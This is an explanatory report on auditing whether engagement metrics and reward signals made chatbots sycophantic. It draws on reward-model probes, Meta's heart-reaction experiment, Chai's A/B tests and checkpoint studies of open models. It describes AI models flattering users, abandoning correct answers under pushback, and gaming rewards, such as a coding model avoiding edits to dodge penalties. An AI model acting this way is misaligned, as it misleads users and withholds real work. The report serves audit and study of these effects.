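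From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspect habits, including padding, needlessly polished language, and repeating the user's details back to them. They then wrote new training examples in which the worse response had one of these habits and was marked as the loser. Retraining the reward models on these examples made them harder to fool overall, more so than the same amount of ordinary preference data did. On sycophancy tests, two reward models improved, but a third got slightly worse.

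In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) try to account for the whole reward. Their program examines how responses change over training and proposes a plain-language objective that might explain the scores. It then looks for prompts where the explanation fits badly and proposes another objective to cover them, building up a short, weighted list. To validate a list, they trained a new model on its objectives instead of the original reward. In every setting they tried, the new model earned over 90 percent as much of the original reward as the original model did.

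That is good evidence that the list captures something important, but the new model could also earn a high reward if the list named a trait that often occurs with the one the reward favors. For example, a list that included "warmth" might do nearly as well if the reward favored flattery. The program can also miss bad incentives, so one run that finds none doesn't show that the reward is free of them. In 34 runs on a reward model meant to promote helpfulness, the program found an undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, 59 percent of the time. The best alternative, which used a hand-written list of 15 objectives, found one in 44 percent of runs.

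### Does the auditor have the right reward?

Reward models differ a good deal, so a test of a public one is weak evidence about a company's own. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model on pairs of similar responses, only one of which contained the keyword "AI". The model scored the response with the keyword higher in 77 percent of pairs, while four outside reward models tended to score it lower. The Skywork model that Wang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to emojis, exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure", though many people would have guessed the opposite.

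Some biases are nonetheless common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard, and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. This makes it more plausible that a company's private reward model favors sycophancy, but it can't show that the reward model did so while a particular chatbot was being trained.

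The auditor therefore needs the exact version of the reward model that the company used, or at least the ability to submit text to it and receive scores. Most of these methods work without access to the model's parameters, so a company could allow the tests without handing over the model. OpenAI has audited at least one of its own rewards this way, the one for a ChatGPT personality.

Developers who use direct preference optimization have no separate reward model to test. But the formula for ideal training can be turned around to recover a reward from the chatbot itself:

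$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z\Big)$$

*Z* is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out when the auditor compares two responses. She needs only the probability of each response before and after preference training. *Alignment Tampering* applied this kind of test to a model trained without a reward model and found that the trained model preferred the response with the keyword in 74 percent of pairs.

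### When several signals add up

The auditor should probe each reward signal separately and then the weighted total, because a probe of one signal doesn't show what the total favored. Suppose flattery adds 0.8 points to a thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.3 and subtracts 0.2 points from an accuracy signal with a weight of 0.7. The total changes by 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2, or +0.10. Without the thumbs-up signal, it would change by −0.14, so adding that signal turned a penalty for flattery into a reward.

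Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) show in *From Constitutions to Control* that changing the weight of a single criterion in a reward can change behavior. They built a reward as a weighted sum of 89 readable criteria, based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. They had three open models rank responses according to those principles and estimated the weights from the rankings. Although the principles discourage sycophancy, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. This is another reason to examine the reward that was used rather than the instructions behind it.

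Gaebler and colleagues next increased the penalty on sycophancy and left the other weights unchanged. They then asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing after the user said they liked or disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, even for a kind of writing left out of training. However, the researchers trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring responses from a fixed pool, and reinforcement learning might produce side effects that this gentler method does not.

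### A favored trait may never have appeared

The covariance theorem implies that training can't reinforce a favored trait if the chatbot never produces it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may apply to some of their findings, and the triple spaces are a likely case. Reber and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how much a trait's effect on the reward carries over to the behavior of a model trained on that reward.

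An auditor can partly address this by sampling many responses from a checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning and counting how often the trait occurs. For flattery, the count will rarely be zero. If the trait was already present, the reward favored it and it then became more common, the case that the reward reinforced it is fairly strong. If the reward did not favor it, the trait may have spread as a by-product or come from somewhere else, as the emojis in Meta's characters may have done. The metric could still have influenced the trait through the choice of training data or the decision to launch.

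### Annotators and users

Even a clear preference for flattery in the reward model doesn't show that a product metric caused it. The preference may have come from paid annotators, who aren't the product's users. It may also have come from the language model on which the reward model was built. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that ten public reward models inherited some of their values this way.

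Sodhi and colleagues provide some evidence about what users prefer. They compared two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. For each reward model, they trained a language model to write a grading guide that would lead an AI judge to make the same choices. The guide for the first group favored accepting the user's premise over questioning it, and a confident tone that confirmed the user's view. The guide for the experts favored accuracy and direct answers, and marked down praise that didn't fit the context.

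This suggests that ordinary users' preferences can make a reward model mildly sycophantic, which is how Sodhi and colleagues interpret it. But the two groups also saw different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the contrast. The guides are also imperfect summaries. Using the guides for ordinary users, the judge agreed with the reward model on about 76 percent of new pairs.

A company could run a better comparison by training two reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs of responses, using annotators' choices for one and users' choices for the other. Probing both would then show how much the users' choices added. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar with gender stereotypes. They altered some of the preference labels to favor stereotyped job recommendations, and as they increased the share of altered labels, the models trained with ordinary reward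 models made more of these recommendations. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, which had not been part of the training.

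## Reading the records of product experiments

One view is that the best evidence comes from a company's A/B tests, because users are randomly assigned to versions of the model, so a change in a metric can be attributed to a particular version. Companies run such tests routinely and may already have the evidence. A reward probe, by contrast, tests a score without involving users, and it can't show whether training on that score changed the chatbot.

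A test shows more about a trait when the versions differ in fewer ways, but a new release usually differs from the old one in many. In the most useful published experiment, Meta trained three versions of an assistant that differed mainly in how much weight the reward gave to users' heart reactions.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues measured how closely hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs were each associated with retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after starting. Their regression controlled for factors such as the number of prompts a user sent on the first day. A heart rate ten percentage points higher among a user's first-day replies was associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs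 with 7 percent lower odds. For a user with a 50 percent chance of staying, 8 percent higher odds would mean a chance of about 52 percent.

The correlation between hearts and retention doesn't show that hearts bring people back, since people who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and also return more. But Han and colleagues wrote that they picked hearts partly because of this correlation, which is good evidence of why Meta chose the metric.

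Because only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million replies in which 10 percent had one. They then trained a reward model to predict which replies had hearts. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time. It seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones.

They then trained three versions of a large Llama model. In each, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

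| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one. The replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, because people often give one as they finish a conversation. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

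### What the experiment proves

Meta's experiment provides most of the evidence an auditor needs. The metric's weight in training was known, and "bye" became more common as the weight rose. All three versions started from the same model, so their pretraining and earlier examples can't explain the difference.

Medical researchers call this pattern a dose-response relationship, because a larger dose goes with a larger effect. It is persuasive because another cause would have to increase along with the dose to explain the pattern. The effect doesn't have to be proportional to the dose. At Meta, the first 0.1 of weight added 1.3 percentage points to the share of replies with "bye", and the next 0.2 added only 0.8.

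A dose-response relationship can show that a metric caused a trait to spread, but an unrewarded trait that spreads as a by-product can follow the same pattern. In the earlier example where only warmth was rewarded, flattery rose from 20 to 27 percent, and doubling the strength of training raises it to 34 percent.

The doubled chance of a heart doesn't show whether "bye" itself was rewarded either, because users may have liked the conversation that was ending or the good wishes that came with the goodbye. The goodbyes in reply to gibberish suggest that the reward model scored closing language highly even when no conversation was ending, but it could still have been rewarding the good wishes. Han and colleagues don't report a reward probe for "bye", though one would have taken very little work.

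A bigger gap is that Han and colleagues report only one training run at each weight and mention no repeats. With a million prompts per version, the measurements of those three models are precise, but they don't show how much the results would vary with new random seeds. Even if the weight had no effect, three runs would fall in the expected order one time in six. Chance probably doesn't explain the change in "bye", whose rate nearly quadrupled, but it might explain the small rise in safety violations. Each run took 256 graphics processors one to two days, so Meta could have done a few more.

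Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts also reduced the relative weight of the other rewards. Helpfulness went from 70 to 54 percent of the total weight, and Han and colleagues blame this kind of competition for the loss of helpfulness. It could also have caused some of the extra goodbyes. A fourth version that rewarded a neutral task instead of hearts would have tested this.

Finally, Han and colleagues overstated how certain the rise in hearts was. Meta randomized users, but Han and colleagues calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, and one enthusiastic user can leave dozens of hearts. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with two versions of Ash, a mental health chatbot, and avoided this problem by sampling one session per user. Their users averaged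 more than eight sessions each, and they estimated that counting every session would have understated the standard error by a factor of almost three. At Meta, a standard error just 8 percent larger would make the 9.7 percent result insignificant at the usual 5 percent level. The 28 percent result would stay significant until the standard error was about three times as large.

### Chai's earlier experiments

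Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters, was rewarding engagement two years before Meta published its study. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking and whether they would ask for a different reply. They used these models to pick each reply from four that the chatbot wrote, a method called best-of-*N* selection, and didn't use them to retrain the chatbot.

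The longest conversations in their A/B tests were 70 percent longer on average than without a reward model. They also followed groups of new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 people in each group:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
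| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. An auditor therefore has to name the exact metric, because a finding about "engagement" could be true of one measure but not another.

Chai's results also show a dose-response pattern. Conversations got longer as the reward model learned from more data, by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Choosing from 8 replies instead of 4 lengthened them by another 6.9 percent, and choosing from 16 by 13.6 percent. The exact figures may be unreliable, since the published paper still has the letter X in place of several numbers.

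Irvine and colleagues didn't measure any trait of the replies, so their experiments show that the reward model increased engagement but not whether it did so through flattery. Their design would make this easy to check. If Chai kept the unsent replies, an auditor could compare the flattery in each reply that was sent with the flattery in the three that weren't, since all four answer the same message from the same user. The company could also switch off the reward model, without any retraining, and see whether the flattery disappeared.

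### Training on a metric and launching on it

At Meta and Chai, a prediction of users' behavior directly influenced the chatbot's replies. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the coding tool Cursor gives users a checkpoint of its model, turns their responses into rewards, and releases an updated checkpoint as often as every five hours. At one point the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward, and the rate of edits stabilized. A change in a trait after a change in the reward is good evidence that the reward was reinforcing the trait, especially if nothing else changed at the same time.

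A company can also keep a metric out of training and use it only to decide what to launch. After the public launch of its AI characters, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4 percent in depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all. Nie and colleagues also switched to a different reinforcement learning method because it did 1.5 percent better on breadth in an A/B test. Choosing a training method this way could affect every later model, even though no reward contained the metric.

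Some companies use metrics both to train models and to decide which candidate to launch, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. An auditor can separate the two effects if the company kept its losing candidates. Suppose the old model flatters on 20 percent of a fixed set of prompts, the five new candidates average 26 percent, and the winner flatters on 28 percent. The launch decision accounts for two of the eight points of increase. The other six arose before the A/B test began, so they must come from training or some other change to the candidates.

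### Choosing the best of five

The effect of a launch decision can be estimated in advance. Suppose a company launches whichever of five candidates has the highest return rate. If return rates among candidates follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A trait with correlation ρ to the return rate then rises by

$$\text{expected rise in the trait} = \rho \times 1.16 \text{ standard deviations}$$

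With a correlation of 0.5, the rise is about 0.58 standard deviations. If the candidates flatter in 20 percent of replies on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's expected rate is about 21.2 percent. Animal breeders use the same rule to predict how selecting for one trait will change another, as in *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*.

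This is an average over many launches. In any one launch, the winner has roughly a one in four chance of flattering less than the average candidate. But if each winner becomes the starting point for five new candidates that vary as much as the last five, the expected rise in flattery over ten launches is 5.8 standard deviations. With only two candidates, the expected rise per launch is about half as large, at 0.28 standard deviations.

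The auditor has to estimate the correlation from past candidates, and there may not be many. If ten versions show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. Ten versions can be enough to show a very strong correlation. Han and colleagues scored replies from ten past versions of Meta's assistant with their reward model and found a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. They suggested using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases likely to earn fewer hearts. A company that did this could select for whatever the reward model favors without using the reward model in training.

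### What an A/B test leaves open

When a company changes several things at once, an A/B test measures their combined effect. Version 10 of Meta's characters began generating images without being asked, and engagement breadth rose by 2.1 percent, but that version also included other improvements. In Cursor's test, users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but the new version was also 10 percent faster. Speed alone can affect how people use a product, since Irvine and colleagues found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent.

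The most visible trait of a failed version also may not have caused the failure. Version 12 of Meta's characters used far more emojis than usual, and depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data, and later versions used fewer emojis. But emoji use had also spiked in version 11, which raised depth of engagement by 18.2 percent. Nie and colleagues' other explanation, that version 12 was trained too hard on its reward model, seems more likely.

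Zhu and colleagues' test of Ash has the same limitation. They trained the chatbot on a reward that combined 26 predictions about users, including whether they would return within a week. In a live test with about 6,700 users per version, the share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. The share of exchanges in which users agreed with the chatbot also rose, from 13.4 to 15.0 percent. Users might have agreed more because the chatbot was sycophantic and told them what they wanted to hear, or because it gave better advice.

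Zhu and colleagues compared ten versions of the reward in simulated conversations. Rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95 percent of the full reward's gain in predicted retention. This makes agreement a plausible cause of the live result, but models simulated the users and predicted the retention figures. Testing the other rewards on real people might be the best way to identify a cause, but a company perhaps shouldn't do it. Zhu and colleagues chose not to, partly because some of the rewards seemed likely to encourage rumination in vulnerable users.

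For less risky traits, the company can test the trait in isolation, as in a reward probe but with users in place of the reward model. It could give two random groups of users the same model, with an added instruction in one group to avoid unearned praise. If users in that group returned less often, and the replies were as accurate, fast and long as in the other group, the company would have fairly good evidence that the metric favors flattery itself.

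Another complication is that people change what they ask for in response to the chatbot. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, splits the difference between an old and a new version's results into two parts:

$$\text{difference} = \underbrace{\sum_s \pi_0(s)\,[\mu_1(s) - \mu_0(s)]}_{\text{different answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_s [\pi_1(s) - \pi_0(s)]\,\mu_1(s)}_{\text{different requests}}$$

*s* is a type of request, π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the old and new versions' requests that are of that type, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the versions' success rates on it. In Li's example, both versions write a usable routine email 90 percent of the time, but the new one succeeds at 70 percent of difficult emails and the old one at 30 percent. Most users of the new version are impressed by a first routine email and ask for a difficult one next. Difficult emails make up eight-ninths of the new version's second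 requests and one-ninth of the old version's.

On those second requests, the old version succeeds 83 percent of the time and the new one 72 percent. Better answers add 4.4 percentage points to the new version's result, but harder requests subtract 15.6. The new version scores lower even though it is at least as good at both tasks. Conversely, a chatbot could raise its success rate by steering people toward easy tasks.

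A change in who uses the product can also distort a measurement of a trait. A version that attracts more amateur poets may flatter more often, even if it answers each message exactly as the old version did. An auditor should therefore measure flattery on a fixed set of prompts as well as in live conversations.

Random assignment doesn't make every comparison reliable. Meta's measure of depth leaves out people who didn't engage at all, and the version people are given can affect whether they engage. If a new version drives away casual users, average depth may rise even though nobody uses the characters more. Week-long tests may also pick up a reaction to novelty that later fades.

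### Which records to request

A summary saying that the new version won is of little use to an auditor. Where the law allows her to demand more, she should ask for:

- **Every candidate, including the losers.** For each one she needs the saved model, the reward weights, the training data, the system prompt and the random seed. At Cursor's fastest pace, a single week could produce more than thirty checkpoints, so the company needs to start keeping these records before anyone asks for them.
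- **The plan for each test.** This should give the dates, how the company assigned users, which metrics it chose in advance and what result would justify a launch. She should also ask about earlier tests that the company stopped or repeated.
- **Results for each user.** With the names removed, these let her recalculate the uncertainty without treating one person's many prompts as independent.
- **Results by type of request.** She needs the mix of requests that each version received, along with its response times and any other product changes during the test.
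- **Samples of replies and measurements of traits.** Nie and colleagues tracked emojis, lists, positive sentiment and other features across 15 versions. They also compared such features in preferred and rejected responses, and after each stage of training. If the company picks among several replies before sending one, she should request the unsent replies and their scores.
- **Repeated training runs.** Companies may have runs that differ only in their seed because a job crashed or an engineer was checking a result, even if they never published them.
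- **The launch decision.** She needs to know who approved the release, which results they saw, and whether they launched a version despite warnings about the trait.

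## Comparing checkpoints to find when a trait appeared

An A/B test compares finished versions of a chatbot. Another view is that the best evidence comes from checkpoints the developer saved during training, because a cause can't come after its effect. If a model already flattered users before preference training began, neither that training nor any thumbs-up data used only at that stage created the habit.

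The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out reinforcement by a metric. A trait that exists before a stage can still grow during it, as agreement did when it rose from 20 to 40 percent in the earlier example. A metric may also have affected training before the checkpoint that seems to predate its influence, for instance by filtering the examples for supervised fine-tuning. And if a company trains each release partly on conversations with the last one, the earliest checkpoint of a new release may already have habits that a metric reinforced a year before.

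### How to run the comparison

The auditor runs the same test prompts with the same settings on every checkpoint and counts how often the trait appears. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a threshold for what counts as a real shift. In its example, a medical chatbot tells users to seek urgent help in 85 percent of emergencies. The figure rises to 90 percent after fine-tuning and falls to 20 percent after a change of prompt. With a threshold of ten points, only the fall to 20 percent counts as a real shift.

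Sampling error matters too. If a checkpoint shows the trait on a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model flatters on 30 percent of 1,000 prompts before preference training and on 34 percent of the same prompts afterward. The auditor can compare the replies pair by pair. If 70 prompts switched from a plain reply to a flattering one and 30 switched the other way, the rise is 4 points plus or minus 1.9. With a separate sample of 1,000 prompts for each checkpoint, the margin would be 4.1 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

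Base models are hard to compare with later checkpoints because they don't reliably behave like assistants. Yang and colleagues gave them plain text with labels such as "Question" and "Answer", and on one test kept only the coherent replies, 15 to 48 percent of the total. This filtering greatly changed Olmo 3's apparent starting point, raising the base model's average sycophancy score from 37 to 53 percent.

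Checkpoints also tend to give different first answers, so a user who objects isn't challenging the same answer each time. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers write the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then add a user's opinion, a challenge or a neutral remark. Responses to the neutral remark show how often a model changes its verdict without pressure.

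### Three open models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues applied three tests to Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, fairly small models whose developers have published a checkpoint from each main stage of training.

The factual test has 1,000 math and medical questions. A simulated user insists on a wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented paper, and the score is the share of correct answers that become wrong. In the opinion test, users describe their background and beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports. A neutral model would agree with the user half the time. The social test uses requests for advice, including 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. It measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

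| Sycophancy score (%) | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Factual, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Opinion, Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
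| Social, Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Social, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

After preference training, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 go through one more stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. SmolLM3's developers instead averaged its parameters with those of another checkpoint.

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The big jumps on the social test came before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role, which seems right for most of these rows.

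But they mainly compare total scores, which makes the later stages look less important than they were. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions started at 72 in the base model and rose by 21.9 points. Supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points, preference training 2.2 and the last stage 11.7. The score after supervised fine-tuning was already 85 percent of the final score, even though nearly two-thirds of the rise came later. An auditor should therefore work out how much of the rise each stage added. It is unclear why the last stage, which was meant to reward checkable answers, made the model so much more agreeable.

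Missing checkpoints can also mislead. The table omits an extra stage of reasoning training that SmolLM3 went through before supervised fine-tuning. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 71 to 96 percent during that stage and then fell slightly, so someone using only the table would credit the rise to the wrong stage. Its score on the factual test fell to 24.5 percent in the extra stage and then more than doubled during supervised fine-tuning, but the table shows only a modest fall.

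Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. On the Reddit posts, preference training raised the share of Olmo 3's replies that validated the poster's feelings from 74 to 88 percent, but lowered the share that accepted the poster's framing of events from 88 to 71 percent. Whether Olmo 3 became more sycophantic depends on which habit the auditor is investigating.

### How firmly the model held its answer

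Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, object to the usual measure of sycophancy, the share of answers that a model changes. That share doesn't separate the influence of the user's opinion from how strongly the model favored its original answer.

They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model families, with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option. If *a* is the model's own answer and *b* is the suggested one, then

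$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(b)}$$

where *p* is a probability without the suggestion and *p*ₛ is the probability with it. The first term is the lead that the model's own answer has at the start. The suggestion can win only if its push is at least as large as that lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the user's suggested answer 20 percent, a lead of 1.1 in natural log probability. If the user's opinion shifts this lead by 1.5 toward the suggested answer, the model changes its answer. After more training, the probabilities are 95 and 2 percent, a lead of 3.9, and even a shift of 2.5 doesn't change the answer. The model now changes its answer less often, even though the user's opinion shifts its log probabilities more.

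Something like this happened in the real models. Training after the base model made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, while suggestions had at least as much effect as before. This may be one reason the base models score highest on Yang and colleagues' factual test. Another may be that their prompt for a second answer ended with the words "Revised Answer", which invite a change.

Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy have different histories. Base models already defer to claims that come with a question and favor a professor over a stranger who is almost always wrong. They compared ten such rankings between base models and their released descendants across four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. But not all of the shift toward a suggested answer was deference, since merely noting that B was one of the options moved models toward B at least half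 as much as a professor's endorsement did.

The tendency to back down in conversation appeared later. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned more correct answers than its base model did at the same level of firmness. When the user instead replied, "I think the answer is B", the later checkpoints switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had got right. The same sentence had changed only 12 to 52 percent of answers when it came with the original question.

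The evidence about when the models began to back down is weaker. For three of the five families, Yao and colleagues tested only the base and released models, and Olmo 2's base model stopped giving usable answers in conversation. That leaves Tülu 3, which was most likely to back down after supervised fine-tuning and less likely after preference training. The tests also used only single-letter answers, and models might behave differently when they explain their reasoning.

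### Why the studies seem to disagree

Researchers had reasons to suspect that preference training made models agree with users. According to Yao and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred in a dataset from Anthropic. But Ethan Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. These findings are compatible, because people's preferences can favor a trait that pretraining produced.

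Yao and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement comes from studying different behaviors. Perez and colleagues tested how models respond to opinions stated in a prompt, while several studies that attributed the behavior to later training tested how models respond to objections in conversation.

There is a sharper conflict over Olmo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same checkpoints as Yang and colleagues and found that preference training more than doubled the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers. They used 11 objections that named no answer, such as "Are you sure?", and in a separate test 6 that named a wrong one:

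| Correct answers abandoned (%) | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, no answer named | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Olmo 3, wrong answer named | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 3, no answer named | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3, wrong answer named | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Even before preference training, Olmo 3 gave in almost every time the objection named a wrong answer, so the training could barely raise that rate. The simulated users in Yang and colleagues' factual test always named a wrong answer, which is probably why preference training seemed to matter so little there. An auditor who tested only one kind of objection could conclude that preference training mattered or that it barely did, depending on which kind they chose.

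For Tülu 3, all three studies found that preference training made the model somewhat less likely to back down. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on the data and the model, and a result from one company's pipeline is weak evidence about another's.

### Did these models have a product metric?

For an auditor, the contents of these open models' preference data matter most. According to Blank and colleagues, nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs contained one response from a large model and one from a small model, with the large model's always marked as preferred. For a similar number of pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. A GPT judge also labeled Tülu 3's pairs, and SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's mixture, partly with new responses from the same large and small models. None of these labels came from users clicking a product's thumbs-up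 button or returning to the product.

So a model can become sycophantic without any product metric in its preference training, and an auditor can't infer from sycophancy alone that a company rewarded engagement. A metric might still have influenced the open models indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that commercial models generated much of the supervised fine-tuning data, and that the details of those models' preference training are secret. If the commercial models were trained on thumbs-up data, the open models could have picked up its effects by imitating them.

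These results also don't show what made a particular product sycophantic, just as lung cancer in people who have never smoked doesn't rule out smoking as the cause of a smoker's cancer. The auditor of a commercial chatbot needs checkpoints from just before and just after training began to use the metric, which may not be the start and end of preference training. Even then, other things may have changed between the two checkpoints.

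### Retraining without the suspected cause

A removal test deals with this directly. The developer returns to the checkpoint from just before the suspected cause was introduced into training, repeats the training from there without it, and measures the trait again. Meta's version with no weight on hearts served this purpose for the habit of saying "bye".

Blank and colleagues ran removal tests on Olmo 3's preference data. They started from the checkpoint that abandoned 12.5 percent of its correct answers when challenged without being offered an alternative. Training on all the pairs had raised this to 31.6 percent. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised it to 21.1 percent, and training only on the pairs from a large and a small model raised it to 38.1 percent. Both sets had about 125,000 pairs, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

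They also reversed the labels on the second set, so that training favored the small model's responses, and the rate fell to 0.6 percent. But this model answered only 39 percent of a standard set of questions correctly, compared with 58 percent with the original labels, and about a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice. A removal test should include a check of the model's general ability, since a model may lose a trait just because training damaged it.

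Removing a thumbs-up signal takes more care than removing a dataset, because the other signals then make up more of the total, which might itself reduce flattery. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls to separate the effect of a change from general drift during training. Here, the company could keep the signal but shuffle its scores among the responses to each prompt. The signal would keep its weight and spread of scores but no longer carry information about what users liked. If flattery fell in this version too, the company could rule out the change in relative weights as the explanation.

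If removing the metric from training doesn't change how much the model flatters users, the metric may still have reinforced the flattery. Paid annotators may also have rewarded it, and either signal might be enough to sustain it. To test this, the company would have to remove each signal alone and then both together. The metric may also have shaped the starting checkpoint, and the test doesn't undo that influence.

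### Telling a steady push from chance

Two training runs can differ because of the random seed alone, so a removal test needs several runs with the thumbs-up signal and several without it. Suppose three models trained with the signal flatter users on 26, 27 and 29 percent of prompts, and three trained without it do so on 20, 21 and 23 percent. If the signal made no difference, the three models trained with it would have the three highest rates one time in twenty. With four models of each kind, the chance of the same pattern would be one in seventy.

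As in Meta's heart experiment, more test prompts can't make up for too few runs. Yang and colleagues tested one checkpoint for each stage, so their confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds. The 3.3-point effect of preference training on Olmo 3's factual score could easily be chance. Blank and colleagues also list only one model for each training recipe. The gap between 21 and 38 percent is less likely to be chance because it is larger, but repeated runs would make this much clearer.

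The effect of the random seed varies with the model and the trait. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, changing the seed moved one harmfulness score by 0.09, but fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case tested, with five runs per case. An auditor should look for this pattern, where the direction of an effect is reliable even if its size varies. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds to measure cognitive biases, and they note that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

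Only the later stages of training need repeating, which usually takes far less computation than building a model from scratch. Six repeats of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would have taken about a tenth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, based on figures that Türkoğlu collected. InstructGPT is an old model, though, and developers may now devote a larger share of computation to reinforcement learning. Six runs of Meta's heart experiment would take roughly 37,000 to 74,000 processor-hours. Testing existing checkpoints takes much less computation. Even Yang and colleagues' scan of every layer inside a model took at most about 24 hours on one processor.

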